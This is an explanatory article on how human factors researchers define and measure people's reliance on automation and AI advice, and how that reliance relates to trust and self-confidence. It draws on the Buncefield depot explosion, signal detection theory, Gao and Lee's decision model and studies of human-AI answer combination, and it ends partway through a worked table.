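# Measuring human reliance on automation and its relation to trust and self-confidence

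## What reliance, trust and self-confidence mean

Reliance on automation is the behaviour of letting a machine's action, advice or silence stand instead of acting on one's own judgment. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have measured it in pilots, drivers, plant operators and student volunteers, because people come to harm both when they rely on a machine too much and when they ignore a good one. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, and self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without it. According to Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, people tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. They define automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so the term covers both a tank gauge and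 an AI system that suggests a diagnosis.

A stuck tank gauge contributed to one of Britain's worst industrial accidents, according to *Buncefield*, the report on its causes by the regulators (the Competent Authority). On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room, and three alarms were meant to sound as the reading passed set heights. At 03:05 the reading stopped rising, below all three alarm levels, while the tank went on filling. Control room staff were used to "working to alarms", and with none sounding, nothing prompted the supervisor to step in. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol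 was spilling from the roof vents. Just after 06:01 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

For two and a half hours, a person responsible for a process did not intervene while the automation gave no alert. On most nights, that would have been the right decision. Not intervening when there is no alert is called no-alert reliance, and it is the narrowest form of reliance and the easiest to measure.

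It is much harder to say what the supervisor thought of the gauge. It had stuck intermittently since the tank was serviced in August, which is a reason to doubt it. But staff also lacked the information they needed to manage incoming fuel precisely, and they had little control over the flow rate or timing of two of the site's three pipelines. Someone in that position might wait for an alarm before acting, either out of trust or because there is too much else to attend to, and an observer would see the same behaviour in either case.

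### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude toward an agent, human or machine, that is supposed to help a person reach a goal. Trust matters only when the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even the resulting vulnerability. To separate these meanings, Lee and See borrowed a four-step chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs supply the information, attitudes evaluate the beliefs, intentions follow from attitudes, and behaviour follows from intentions as far as circumstances allow.

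An operator who knows that a gauge stuck twice last month holds a belief. The unease this belief produces is an attitude, in this case low trust. If the operator decides to check the level by other means every hour, that decision is an intention, and carrying out the checks is behaviour. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and self-confidence also help to shape the intention. Lack of time or a configuration error can then prevent the operator from acting on it, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on but be unable to.

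If trust and reliance were not defined separately, the claim that people rely on what they trust would be true by definition and could not be tested. The claim is sometimes false. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) review cases in which people reported high trust but chose to work manually, and others in which people reported low trust but over-used a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. They conclude that the same level of trust can accompany different behaviour, and they would rather study the behaviour directly. Lee and See had already granted that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, so the disagreement is mostly about how useful it is to measure trust.

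Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do, but they have to ask people about trust and self-confidence. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) used one question to measure how much participants trusted the system and another to measure how confident they were in the decisions they had just made. Both used five-point scales so that the answers could be compared. The confidence question fits the definition of self-confidence well after a block of unaided work, but less clearly after a block with the aid, because the decisions being rated were partly the machine's. Even after unaided work, the rating measures people's belief in their ability rather than their actual skill. People tend to overestimate their own performance, especially on hard tasks.

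### Three senses of "reliance"

Researchers apply the word to at least three different acts, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

One form of reliance is handing over control, as when an operator switches a pump to its automatic controller or a pilot engages the autopilot. Researchers measure it as the share of time the automation is in control. Lee and See mostly describe reliance this way, as engaging or disengaging the automation, though they concede that it is often a matter of degree. Handing over control affects how trust develops, because an operator who returns a pump to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would have performed, and so has little chance to learn that it has improved.

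The sense of reliance that fits Buncefield is no-alert reliance, which Drnec and colleagues describe as accepting, often tacitly, that the lack of an alarm reflects the true state of the world. Its counterpart, compliance, means doing what an alert directs when it sounds. The distinction comes from the engineer Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a visual detection task with the help of a warning indicator that was either on or off, and the results suggested that compliance and reliance may be two dimensions of trust in warnings. Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, instead calls them two forms of response. Later definitions also vary. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) defines reliance as a tendency to refrain from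 action and on the same page calls it a type of trust, while *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes it as the operator's cognitive state while the alarm is silent. Researchers can score reliance without first deciding what caused it only if they define it as behaviour.

The remaining sense of reliance is taking advice, where the machine offers an answer and the person either adopts it or does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), participants gave an initial response and then a final one, which shows whether the aid changed anyone's mind. Without the initial response, agreement with the machine is weak evidence of reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer alone.

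A single display can blur these distinctions. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants inspected simulated products with an aid that showed either a red bar reading "Sort out" or a green bar reading "Pass". A participant who let a product through on a green bar was both refraining from action in the absence of an alert and following explicit advice. In the laboratory, "no alert" often means a visible all-clear, whereas at Buncefield it meant only that no alarm went off.

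Lee and See, summarizing Meyer's 2001 article, divide automation into two types. "Reliance-oriented" automation indicates that the system is operating normally, and operators act when that indication stops. "Compliance-oriented" automation, such as a hazard warning, indicates that something is wrong, and operators act when the indication appears. This classifies machines, whereas Meyer's compliance and reliance are two responses that one user can make to the same warning system. A missing signal is the cue to act in Lee and See's reliance-oriented design, but under the later definition of reliance, a missing alert is the reason not to act. For example, a lamp in the Buncefield control room that stayed lit only while the gauge registered movement during filling would have gone dark at 03:05. A supervisor relying on the lamp in Lee and See's sense would then have got up to look, but one relying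 on the alarms in the later sense had no reason to. Lee and See can therefore be cited for a theory of why people rely on automation, but a measure of non-intervention has to come from Meyer's line of work.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. They define use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause of it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard to how this affects human performance. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They illustrate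 disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Both words imply that the operator chose badly, and a bad outcome alone does not show that. Someone who relies on a machine that is right 99 times in 100 will be wrong once in those 100 times and may still have chosen sensibly. Lee and See likewise note that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some of the outcomes will be incorrect. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write cautiously of "apparent over-reliance" when an operator fails to react. Operators can also make the wrong choice for different reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes operators who do not realise that they can choose between manual and automatic work, those who misjudge which would serve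 them better, and those who knowingly pick the worse one. Of these reasons, only misjudgment has much to do with miscalibrated trust.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A person who trusts an excellent machine and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular component or moment. A Buncefield operator with high specificity would have doubted the gauge on Tank 912 after August without doubting every gauge on the site. People do not automatically adjust their trust this finely, even with help. In *The Influence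 of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants' trust did not follow changes in their aid's reliability from block to block, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance.

### Hits, misses and predictive values

Researchers use signal detection theory, which came out of the study of perception, to assess how good an alarm is and hence how much reliance it deserves. An event is either present or absent and an alarm either sounds or stays off, which gives four outcomes. An alarm that sounds is a hit if there is an event and a false alarm if there isn't. An alarm that stays off is a miss if there is an event, as at Buncefield, and a correct rejection if there isn't.

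Suppose an alarm monitors a process for 1,000 periods, 100 of which contain an event, with these invented counts:

| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 90/100, or 0.9, and the false alarm rate is 90/900, or 0.1. Behind these rates the theory places two overlapping bell curves, one for the evidence the alarm receives when nothing is wrong and one for the evidence it receives during an event. The alarm sounds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

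d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, this alarm has a d' of 2.56 and a c of 0. It would go off on slight evidence if c were negative and only on strong evidence if c were positive.

An operator does not see hit rates and has to judge whether an event is present by whether an alert sounds. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the chance that an event is present given an alert, here 90/180, or 0.5. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that no event is present given no alert, here 810/820, or about 0.99. An operator who never acted without an alert would be right in 810 of the 820 silent periods and miss an event in the other 10.

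Predictive values depend on how common events are (the base rate) as well as on the alarm. If half of all periods contain an event, the same alarm has a PPV and NPV of 0.9, which is the setup Wiczorek and Meyer used for the better of their two aids. If one period in a hundred contains an event, PPV drops to about 0.08 and NPV rises to 0.999. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on designers who set thresholds without considering the base rate. Designers of safety systems also tend to set thresholds low to miss as few events as possible. Lowering the threshold of the alarm in the table until it catches 98 events out of 100 leaves d' at 2.56 and reduces c to about −0.77. It also raises the number of false alarms from 90 to about 275 and reduces PPV to 0.26.

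Following Meyer's 2004 analysis, Wiczorek and colleagues explain that compliance should logically depend on positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance on negative predictive value (NPV). The number of false alarms doesn't directly help an operator decide whether to hold off acting while the alarm is silent.

Reliability, the proportion of cases in which the automation is correct, combines misses and false alarms into one figure. The alarm in the table is correct in 900 periods out of 1,000, a reliability of 0.9. An alarm that never sounds would also be correct in 900, but it would miss every event. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a reliability of 70–75% as the level below which an aid may do more harm than good. Such a threshold can hold only for tasks with a given mix of events, because where events are rare, an alarm that never sounds easily exceeds it.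 Perfect reliability is unambiguous because it means there are no misses and no false alarms. PPV and NPV are then both 1, d' has no finite value, and doing nothing while the alarm is silent is always correct.

People also have a d' and a c, so misuse and disuse can be defined by comparing a person's sensitivity with the system's. Wiczorek and Meyer reason that a person should do the task manually if their own sensitivity is higher than the system's, and should rely on the system if it is lower. Their two aids had sensitivities of 2.6 and 1.05, and five people who tried the task beforehand averaged 1.65 unaided. For someone of that ability, ignoring the better aid is disuse and following the worse one is misuse. This standard is easiest to apply when both kinds of error are equally serious, as they were in that experiment, where every wrong decision lost ten points. In a fuel depot, a needless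 check takes a few minutes but a missed overfill can destroy the site, so an operator may have good reason to look at the tank even when the alarm is the better detector.

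## Lee and See's theory of trust, self-confidence and reliance

An operator at work cannot calculate d' for an alarm, let alone for their own judgment. According to Lee and See, people go by trust instead. It guides them when a machine is too complex to understand fully and when a situation requires something no procedure covers. Their theory describes where trust comes from, what else affects the decision to rely on automation, and how the results of that decision change trust.

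### From information to reliance and back

Trust starts from information about the machine, which Lee and See sort into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. At Buncefield, the gauge's record of sticking since August was information about performance. An explanation of why it stuck would have been information about process, and a note on whether the designers meant the alarms to be the routine signal to stop filling would have been information about purpose.

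People use one kind of information about a machine to infer another. New operators have seen little of a machine's performance, but they may trust it at first because they have read in its documentation what it is for. Trust based on a single kind of information tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only that a controller has always worked has little reason to keep trusting it after a failure, but one who understands the fault can learn to work around it.

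Lee and See doubt that people calculate much from this information. People can reason about a machine, or they can rely on its reputation and their expectations of machines of that type. But trust is ultimately an emotional response, and Lee and See argue that feeling affects reasoning more than the reverse. A display can therefore change people's trust in a machine without changing what the machine can do. In one experiment they cite, more realistic images in a target-spotting display increased people's trust and their reliance on its cues.

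Trust, along with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and effort, then affects whether operators intend to rely on the automation. Curiosity can also affect this intention, since operators sometimes accept worse results for a while to find out how a controller behaves. Because operators may not have time to act on their intention, some researchers want automation to have final authority over time-critical decisions.

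Relying on the machine gives the operator new information about it, which can change their trust and so their later reliance. Suppose two operators differ slightly in how much they trust a pump controller, and only one of them switches it on. That operator sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other learns nothing new about it and has no reason to reconsider. A small initial difference can therefore end with one person always using automatic control and the other always working manually. High trust can also sustain itself because people check a trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

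The loop works almost in reverse for alarms, because an operator who relies on a silent alarm learns little about it. The alarm is silent both when there is no event and when it misses one, and only someone who checks the tank will discover a miss before it does damage.

### What the theory claims about self-confidence

Lee and See (2004) write that operators with high self-confidence and low trust are "more inclined to rely on manual control", and that operators with low self-confidence are more inclined towards automatic control. They base both statements on John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments with a simulated plant. The statements describe tendencies and do not define reliance by subtracting self-confidence from trust or by setting a cut-off. Self-confidence is also only one of several attitudes that combine with trust. The usual summary of the theory, that people rely on a machine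 when they trust it more than themselves, is therefore stronger than what the paper claims.

It also leaves open what people do when trust and self-confidence are both high or both low. The second case arose in a driving study that Lee and See mention, where drivers who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves were in a double bind, and their workload went up.

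Lee and See also cite evidence on how self-confidence changes the effect of trust. When a vehicle navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, students were more self-confident than pilots, trusted the automation less and gave it fewer tasks. But the pilots were also more used to automation, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of self-confidence.

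Later researchers, Lee among them, turned the tendency into a rule that people rely on the automation if their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise do the task themselves. The rule leaves out workload, effort and perceived risk. This stronger reading is still current, and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes trust and self-confidence as "governing reliance decisions". *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a dissertation, applies it more narrowly. Where people choose when to switch automation on, a small body of research suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects the choice, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. Where the automation is always present, accuracy, difficulty and prior experience all contribute to how much people rely on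 it.

### The rule as a threshold and as a curve

Write T for trust, S for self-confidence and D for the difference T − S. As a threshold, the rule is

rely if D > 0; otherwise work manually.

Taken literally, this means that someone whose trust exceeds their self-confidence by a hair relies on the machine every time. A smoother version makes reliance more probable as D grows:

probability of relying = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − b)))

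This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of D at which the person is equally likely to rely or not. When b is zero and k is very large, the curve approximates the threshold.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, obtained a k of 5.13 and a b of −0.09. On that curve, a person uses the machine 61% of the time when they trust it exactly as much as themselves (D = 0), 95% when D is 0.5, and 11% when D is −0.5. The curve fits very well (R² = 0.97), but it describes simulated operators from their own model. Earlier experiments provide the evidence that real operators follow a curve of this shape.

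### Preference that builds up over time

Under both versions of the rule, a person with a given level of trust and self-confidence would behave the same way regardless of what they had been doing a minute earlier. Gao and Lee wanted a model in which preference takes time to form and each decision affects the next, so they built one on decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993.

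In decision field theory, a person who is deliberating shifts attention between possible events. Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. If the automation has a fault, automatic control loses 500 points and manual control gains 200. If a fault affects manual control, automatic control gains 500 and manual control loses 200. Someone who gives 40% of their attention to an automation fault and 60% to a manual one values automatic control at 100 and manual control at −40, a difference of 140 in favour of the automation. This difference fluctuates as their attention shifts. Their preference accumulates these differences until it crosses a threshold, and then they choose. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) groups the theory with sequential sampling models, which represent a decision as a random walk towards a boundary.

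The original theory covers a single decision, whereas an operator decides again and again. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over from one decision to the next. At each step n, while the operator can see how the automation is performing, the model makes three updates:

belief(n) = belief(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)]

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief(n) + noise

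preference(n) = trust(n) − self-confidence(n)

In the first line, the operator's belief moves towards the automation's true capability, quickly if the interface is transparent (b₁ close to 1) and slowly if it is not. In the second, trust moves towards that belief at rate s. Self-confidence follows from beliefs about manual capability in the same way. If the operator cannot see how the automation is performing, the belief drifts back towards its initial value.

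An operator on automatic control switches to manual only when preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. With Gao and Lee's setting of θ = 0.27, a person whose trust exceeds their self-confidence by 0.1 stays in their current mode. Two people with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore use different modes, which is impossible under the comparison rule.

To calculate the delay, suppose trust starts at 1, self-confidence stays at 0.5, and a fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. If the interface is perfectly transparent, s is 0.5 and there is no noise, trust falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225 over the next five steps. Under the comparison rule, the operator would take over at the second step, when trust first drops below self-confidence, but in the model, preference does not pass −0.27 until the fifth step.

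Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic control, which the operator could disengage at any time. On some trials, faults of increasing size affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Some operators heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74–79% of the variance in how many operators relied on the automation and how much of each trial they relied on it for.

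That is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose some parameter values because they best matched the same data, so it is not a successful prediction. They also altered one parameter at a time in a condition where the full model accounts for 79% of the variance. Setting θ to zero makes simulated operators switch modes constantly and reduces the variance explained to 6%. Raising θ to 0.7 makes them keep their first choice and reduces it to 4%. Removing the lag between belief and trust reduces it only to 77%. These data therefore support a reluctance to switch much more strongly than they support gradual changes in trust.

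The model could also explain conflicting results on how people respond when faulty automation recovers. In a further simulation, operators returned to the automation fairly soon if they could see its performance while in manual control, but kept working manually for longer if they could see its performance only while using it.

### When the rule gives the right answer

The comparison rule is a hypothesis about what people do. Whether they do well by it depends on how accurate the person and the machine actually are. Let R be the automation's reliability, h the person's accuracy when working alone, and r the share of cases in which the person follows the automation. If that share is a fair sample of all cases,

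expected accuracy = rR + (1 − r)h = h + r(R − h).

Each extra case a person leaves to the automation changes the expected number of correct answers by R − h, where R is the automation's accuracy and h is the person's own. The best r, the share of cases left to the automation, is therefore 1 if R is greater than h and 0 if it is smaller. Relying on the automation for only some cases gives an accuracy between h and R. For example, if R is 0.85 and h is 0.75, someone who follows the automation in 60% of cases has an expected accuracy of 0.81.

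Suppose that trust and self-confidence are both estimates of the chance of being right. A calibrated person working with this machine has a trust of 0.85 and a self-confidence of 0.75. D is 0.10, so under the threshold rule they always follow the machine and are right in 85 cases out of 100. (If they followed Gao and Lee's curve instead, they would rely on the machine about 73% of the time and be right in about 82 cases.) A second person is just as skilled but has seen the machine make some glaring errors, and has a trust of 0.70 and a self-confidence of 0.80. Their D is −0.10, so under the same rule they always work alone and are right in 75 cases out of 100.

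Call the error in trust e_T and the error in self-confidence e_S, so that T = R + e_T and S = h + e_S. Then

T − S = (R − h) + (e_T − e_S).

The rule picks the worse option when the combined error in trust and self-confidence is opposite in direction to the true gap, R − h, and larger than it. Errors of the same size and direction cancel, so a person who overrates the machine and themselves equally will still choose correctly. Small errors can reverse a narrow gap, but the wrong choice then loses little accuracy. The second person's trust is 0.15 too low and their self-confidence is 0.05 too high, for a combined error of 0.20, twice the amount needed to reverse the gap of 0.10.

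Calibration is therefore unnecessary for any single choice but becomes necessary when capability changes. If trust stays at 0.85 while the machine's reliability falls to 0.65, a person with a self-confidence of 0.75 will keep relying on the machine and do worse than they would alone. The rule gives the right answer for all values of R and h only if trust tracks R and self-confidence tracks h.

In the evidence that Lee and See review, trust is only loosely related to reliability. It tends to reflect a machine's worst behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results reduces trust more than a large but constant one. People trust and rely on a machine less if it performs badly at first, even if it later improves. Researchers' estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%.

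Self-confidence can also be biased. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that imitated their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. This preference did not reduce their accuracy, since R equalled h, but it would also lead them to reject a machine that was slightly better than they were.

### Scales, stakes and workload

The examples so far put trust and self-confidence on the same scale, as probabilities, but questionnaires usually do not. If someone rates their trust in the system 4 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves 3 out of 5, a point of trust may not equal a point of confidence, and equal ratings may not mean equal expected accuracy. In the logistic version, a constant offset between the scales would show up in b, where it could not be distinguished from a liking for automation. If one scale is also more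 stretched than the other, trust and self-confidence need separate weights instead of a single D. Finding that reliance rises with trust and falls with self-confidence would then support the tendencies Lee and See describe, but not the rule, which also requires equal weights and a switch at zero. Asking people how many cases in 100 they and the machine would each get right would put both answers on the same scale, so that subtracting one from the other is meaningful.

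The relation between confidence and reliance also depends on when researchers ask about confidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants with higher baseline confidence relied slightly less on the advice, as expected from the theory, though the effect was on the edge of statistical significance (a coefficient of −0.03, p = 0.05). Higher confidence in decisions made with the AI's help was associated with more reliance (0.08, p < 0.001). One possible reason is that people feel more certain after agreeing with an AI system.

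Accuracy may not be what the person is trying to maximise. Gao and Lee point to an analysis by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman that compares the expected value of human and automatic control, which means weighting each outcome by its cost or benefit. Let c_A be the average cost of an automation error, c_H the average cost of a human error, and w the cost of the time and attention that manual work takes. Relying then pays when

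(1 − R) × c_A < (1 − h) × c_H + w.

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful and manual work takes no attention from other work, this reduces to R > h. But suppose the machine, with a reliability of 0.85, errs by missing overfills, each a loss of 10 units, and the person, with an accuracy of 0.75, errs by making needless checks, each a loss of 1. Over 100 cases, the machine's errors add up to a loss of 150 and the person's to 25, so the person should do the work despite being less accurate. Now suppose the accuracies are reversed, every error is a loss of 1, and each manual decision takes 0.15 units' worth of attention from other work. The total loss over 100 cases is then 25 with the machine and 30 without it, so a busy operator may be right to rely on a machine they trust less than themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that reliance rose under time pressure, which could reflect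 either a sensible trade-off of this kind or hasty acceptance of advice.

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) replace self-confidence with a broader judgment of the possible gains and losses of going without an AI system. People weigh these against the possible gains and losses of using it, and self-confidence is just one influence on the first judgment. In their example, a driver's usual motorway route will almost certainly get them to work slightly early, but an outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which might save time or might be congested. A driver who judges the navigation system accurately can still be wrong to follow it if they underrate their own ability to find the way. Risk aversion can also affect the decision, because two options with the same average result can differ in how badly they might turn out. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that difference.

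### Choosing one source or combining both

The accuracy formula also assumes that people follow the machine in a representative sample of cases. They can do better if they know where it is weak. Suppose that in half of all cases the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, and that in the other half the machine is right 75% of the time and the person 80%. The machine's overall accuracy, R, is still 0.85, and the person's, h, is still 0.75. A person who can tell the two halves apart and relies on the machine only in the first reaches an accuracy of 0.875, which is higher than the machine's. This requires trust with high specificity, meaning trust that varies with the kind of case.

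A person can also use both sources in the same case. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who answers a yes-or-no question after seeing an AI system's assessment. The model expresses the person's evidence and the AI's evidence as log-likelihood ratios, which are positive if the evidence favours yes, negative if it favours no, and further from zero the stronger the evidence is. The person multiplies each ratio by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is positive.

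Kong and colleagues measure how informative a source is by its capability, τ. A source with capability τ has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)) on its own, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let H stand for the human, A for the AI, w for the weights, and λ for the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The accuracy of the team is Φ(q), where

q = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ)).

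The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. People who treat overlapping evidence as independent show what economists call correlation neglect, which in the simplest case means giving both sources full weight whatever the overlap. For the person and machine in the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.85, the formula gives these results:

| Overlap (λ) | Always follow the machine | Best combination | Combination with correlation neglect |
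|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| 0.4 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.839 |

When the person and the machine have independent evidence, combining their judgments is four percentage points more accurate than using the machine alone, even though the person is clearly less accurate than the machine. Following the comparison rule would lose this gain. At an overlap of 0.4, the machine already has about 94% of the person's evidence, so the person has almost nothing to add, and including their judgment makes the result worse.

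A weak and redundant AI system can leave a person worse off than no help. If the overlap is 0.9 and the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, this happens whenever the AI has less than 80% of the person's capability. If they give it half weight, the threshold is 60%. Underweighting the AI therefore protects people who neglect overlap, but they also gain less from a strong AI. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust, but it describes how a person uses evidence, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude.

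Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw an answer from one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it would have in the best combination. Overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so in theory there was much to gain from combining the workers' evidence with the AI's.

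The workers did little or no better than if they had simply followed the AI. Those with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. Those with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. It picked the answer more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers having read the AI's answer and judged its reasoning, which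 gave them information that the rule lacked and that no overall rating of trust or self-confidence would contain.

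## Measuring reliance as not intervening when there is no alert

Testing the comparison rule requires a measure of reliance that does not depend on what people report about their trust, because reports and behaviour often differ. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites an experiment in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. It also cites an experiment with a conversational bot, in which the researchers called the mismatch a "trust reliance paradox". Researchers can count how often people do not intervene while there is no alert, but turning that count into a sound measure of reliance is harder, because people can leave things alone for reasons unrelated to the machine.

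### Alerts and silence

A cockpit light might warn of carburettor ice, which can stop an aircraft's engine. A pilot complies with the light by turning on the carburettor heating when the light comes on, and relies on it by leaving the heating off while the light is off.

False alarms happen only when the light is on, and misses happen only when it is off. A record of misses therefore does not help the pilot judge a lit light, and the same is true of false alarms when the light is off. This is why, in Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance only on its negative predictive value (NPV).

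Wiczorek and colleagues built alarms whose PPV and NPV varied separately. Their participants searched blurred images for a target that was present half the time. Two of the alarms had the same NPV, 0.9, but one had a PPV of 0.75 and the other a PPV of 0.95. Given these figures, the first alarm must sound in about 62% of trials and the second in about 47%. The second is a much better detector, with a sensitivity (d') of 3.03 compared with 1.93 for the first. But when either alarm is silent, the chance of a target is one in ten, so a participant who knew the figures would respond to silence in the same way with either alarm.

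Outside the laboratory, PPV and NPV usually change together, since lowering an alarm's threshold reduces PPV and raises NPV. Operators also rarely know either value. Someone who has experienced many false alarms may reasonably suspect that the device is badly made and also misses events. The principle describes what well-informed people should do, and any effect of false alarms on reliance is a departure from it that needs explaining.

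### Raw shares and response times

The simplest score for reliance is a share:

raw reliance = no-alert cases without intervention / all no-alert cases.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) measured reliance as the share of the aid's no-target reports that a participant accepted by passing the bag as OK. It measured compliance as the share of the aid's target reports that the participant confirmed.

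A raw share needs no unaided trials, but it can be high even for people who ignore the aid. Suppose someone working alone reports 80% of events and also reports an event in 20% of the cases without one. They are given an aid with an NPV of 0.9 and never look at it. Of every 100 cases in which the aid is silent, 90 contain no event, and the person leaves 72 of those alone. They also miss two of the ten events, so their raw reliance is 0.74 even though they never relied on the aid. With an NPV of 0.7, the same person would score 0.62. A researcher comparing the two aids could wrongly conclude that people rely more on the better one, when the scores differ only because its silent cases contain fewer events.

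Comparing the share with unaided work only partly solves the problem. If half of all cases contain an event, this person leaves 0.50 of cases alone without the aid. Subtracting that from 0.74 still leaves an apparent reliance of 0.24. A sound score has to separate cases with an event from cases without one.

Response time is an alternative. People who accept an all-clear should need less time to decide that nothing is wrong, so researchers can score reliance as

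time for correct "no event" answers unaided − time for correct "no event" answers without an alert.

Someone who takes 3.0 seconds unaided and 2.4 seconds after an all-clear has a score of 0.6 seconds. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, interpret the speed of responses to alerts similarly. They take a fast response to indicate trust and a slow one to indicate that the person wants to evaluate the alert first. But people also speed up with practice, so the score will exaggerate reliance if the unaided block comes only at the start of an experiment. The measure also works only if people have to answer in every case, so it could not be applied to the Buncefield supervisor, who did nothing while the alarms were silent and therefore had no response time.

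### The criterion shift

Wiczorek and colleagues based their score on the criterion, c, which shows how much evidence a person demands before reporting an event. They calculated it from the participant's own hits and false alarms, separately for unaided trials, trials with an alert and trials without one. In trials without an alert, a hit is an event that the alarm missed and the participant reported anyway. The scores are

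reliance = c(no alert) − c(unaided)

compliance = c(unaided) − c(alert).

A person who relies on silence demands more evidence before reporting an event, which raises c. A person who complies with alerts demands less, which lowers it. The following invented results show the calculation:

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.68 |
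| No alert | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Alert | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.82 | 1.64 |

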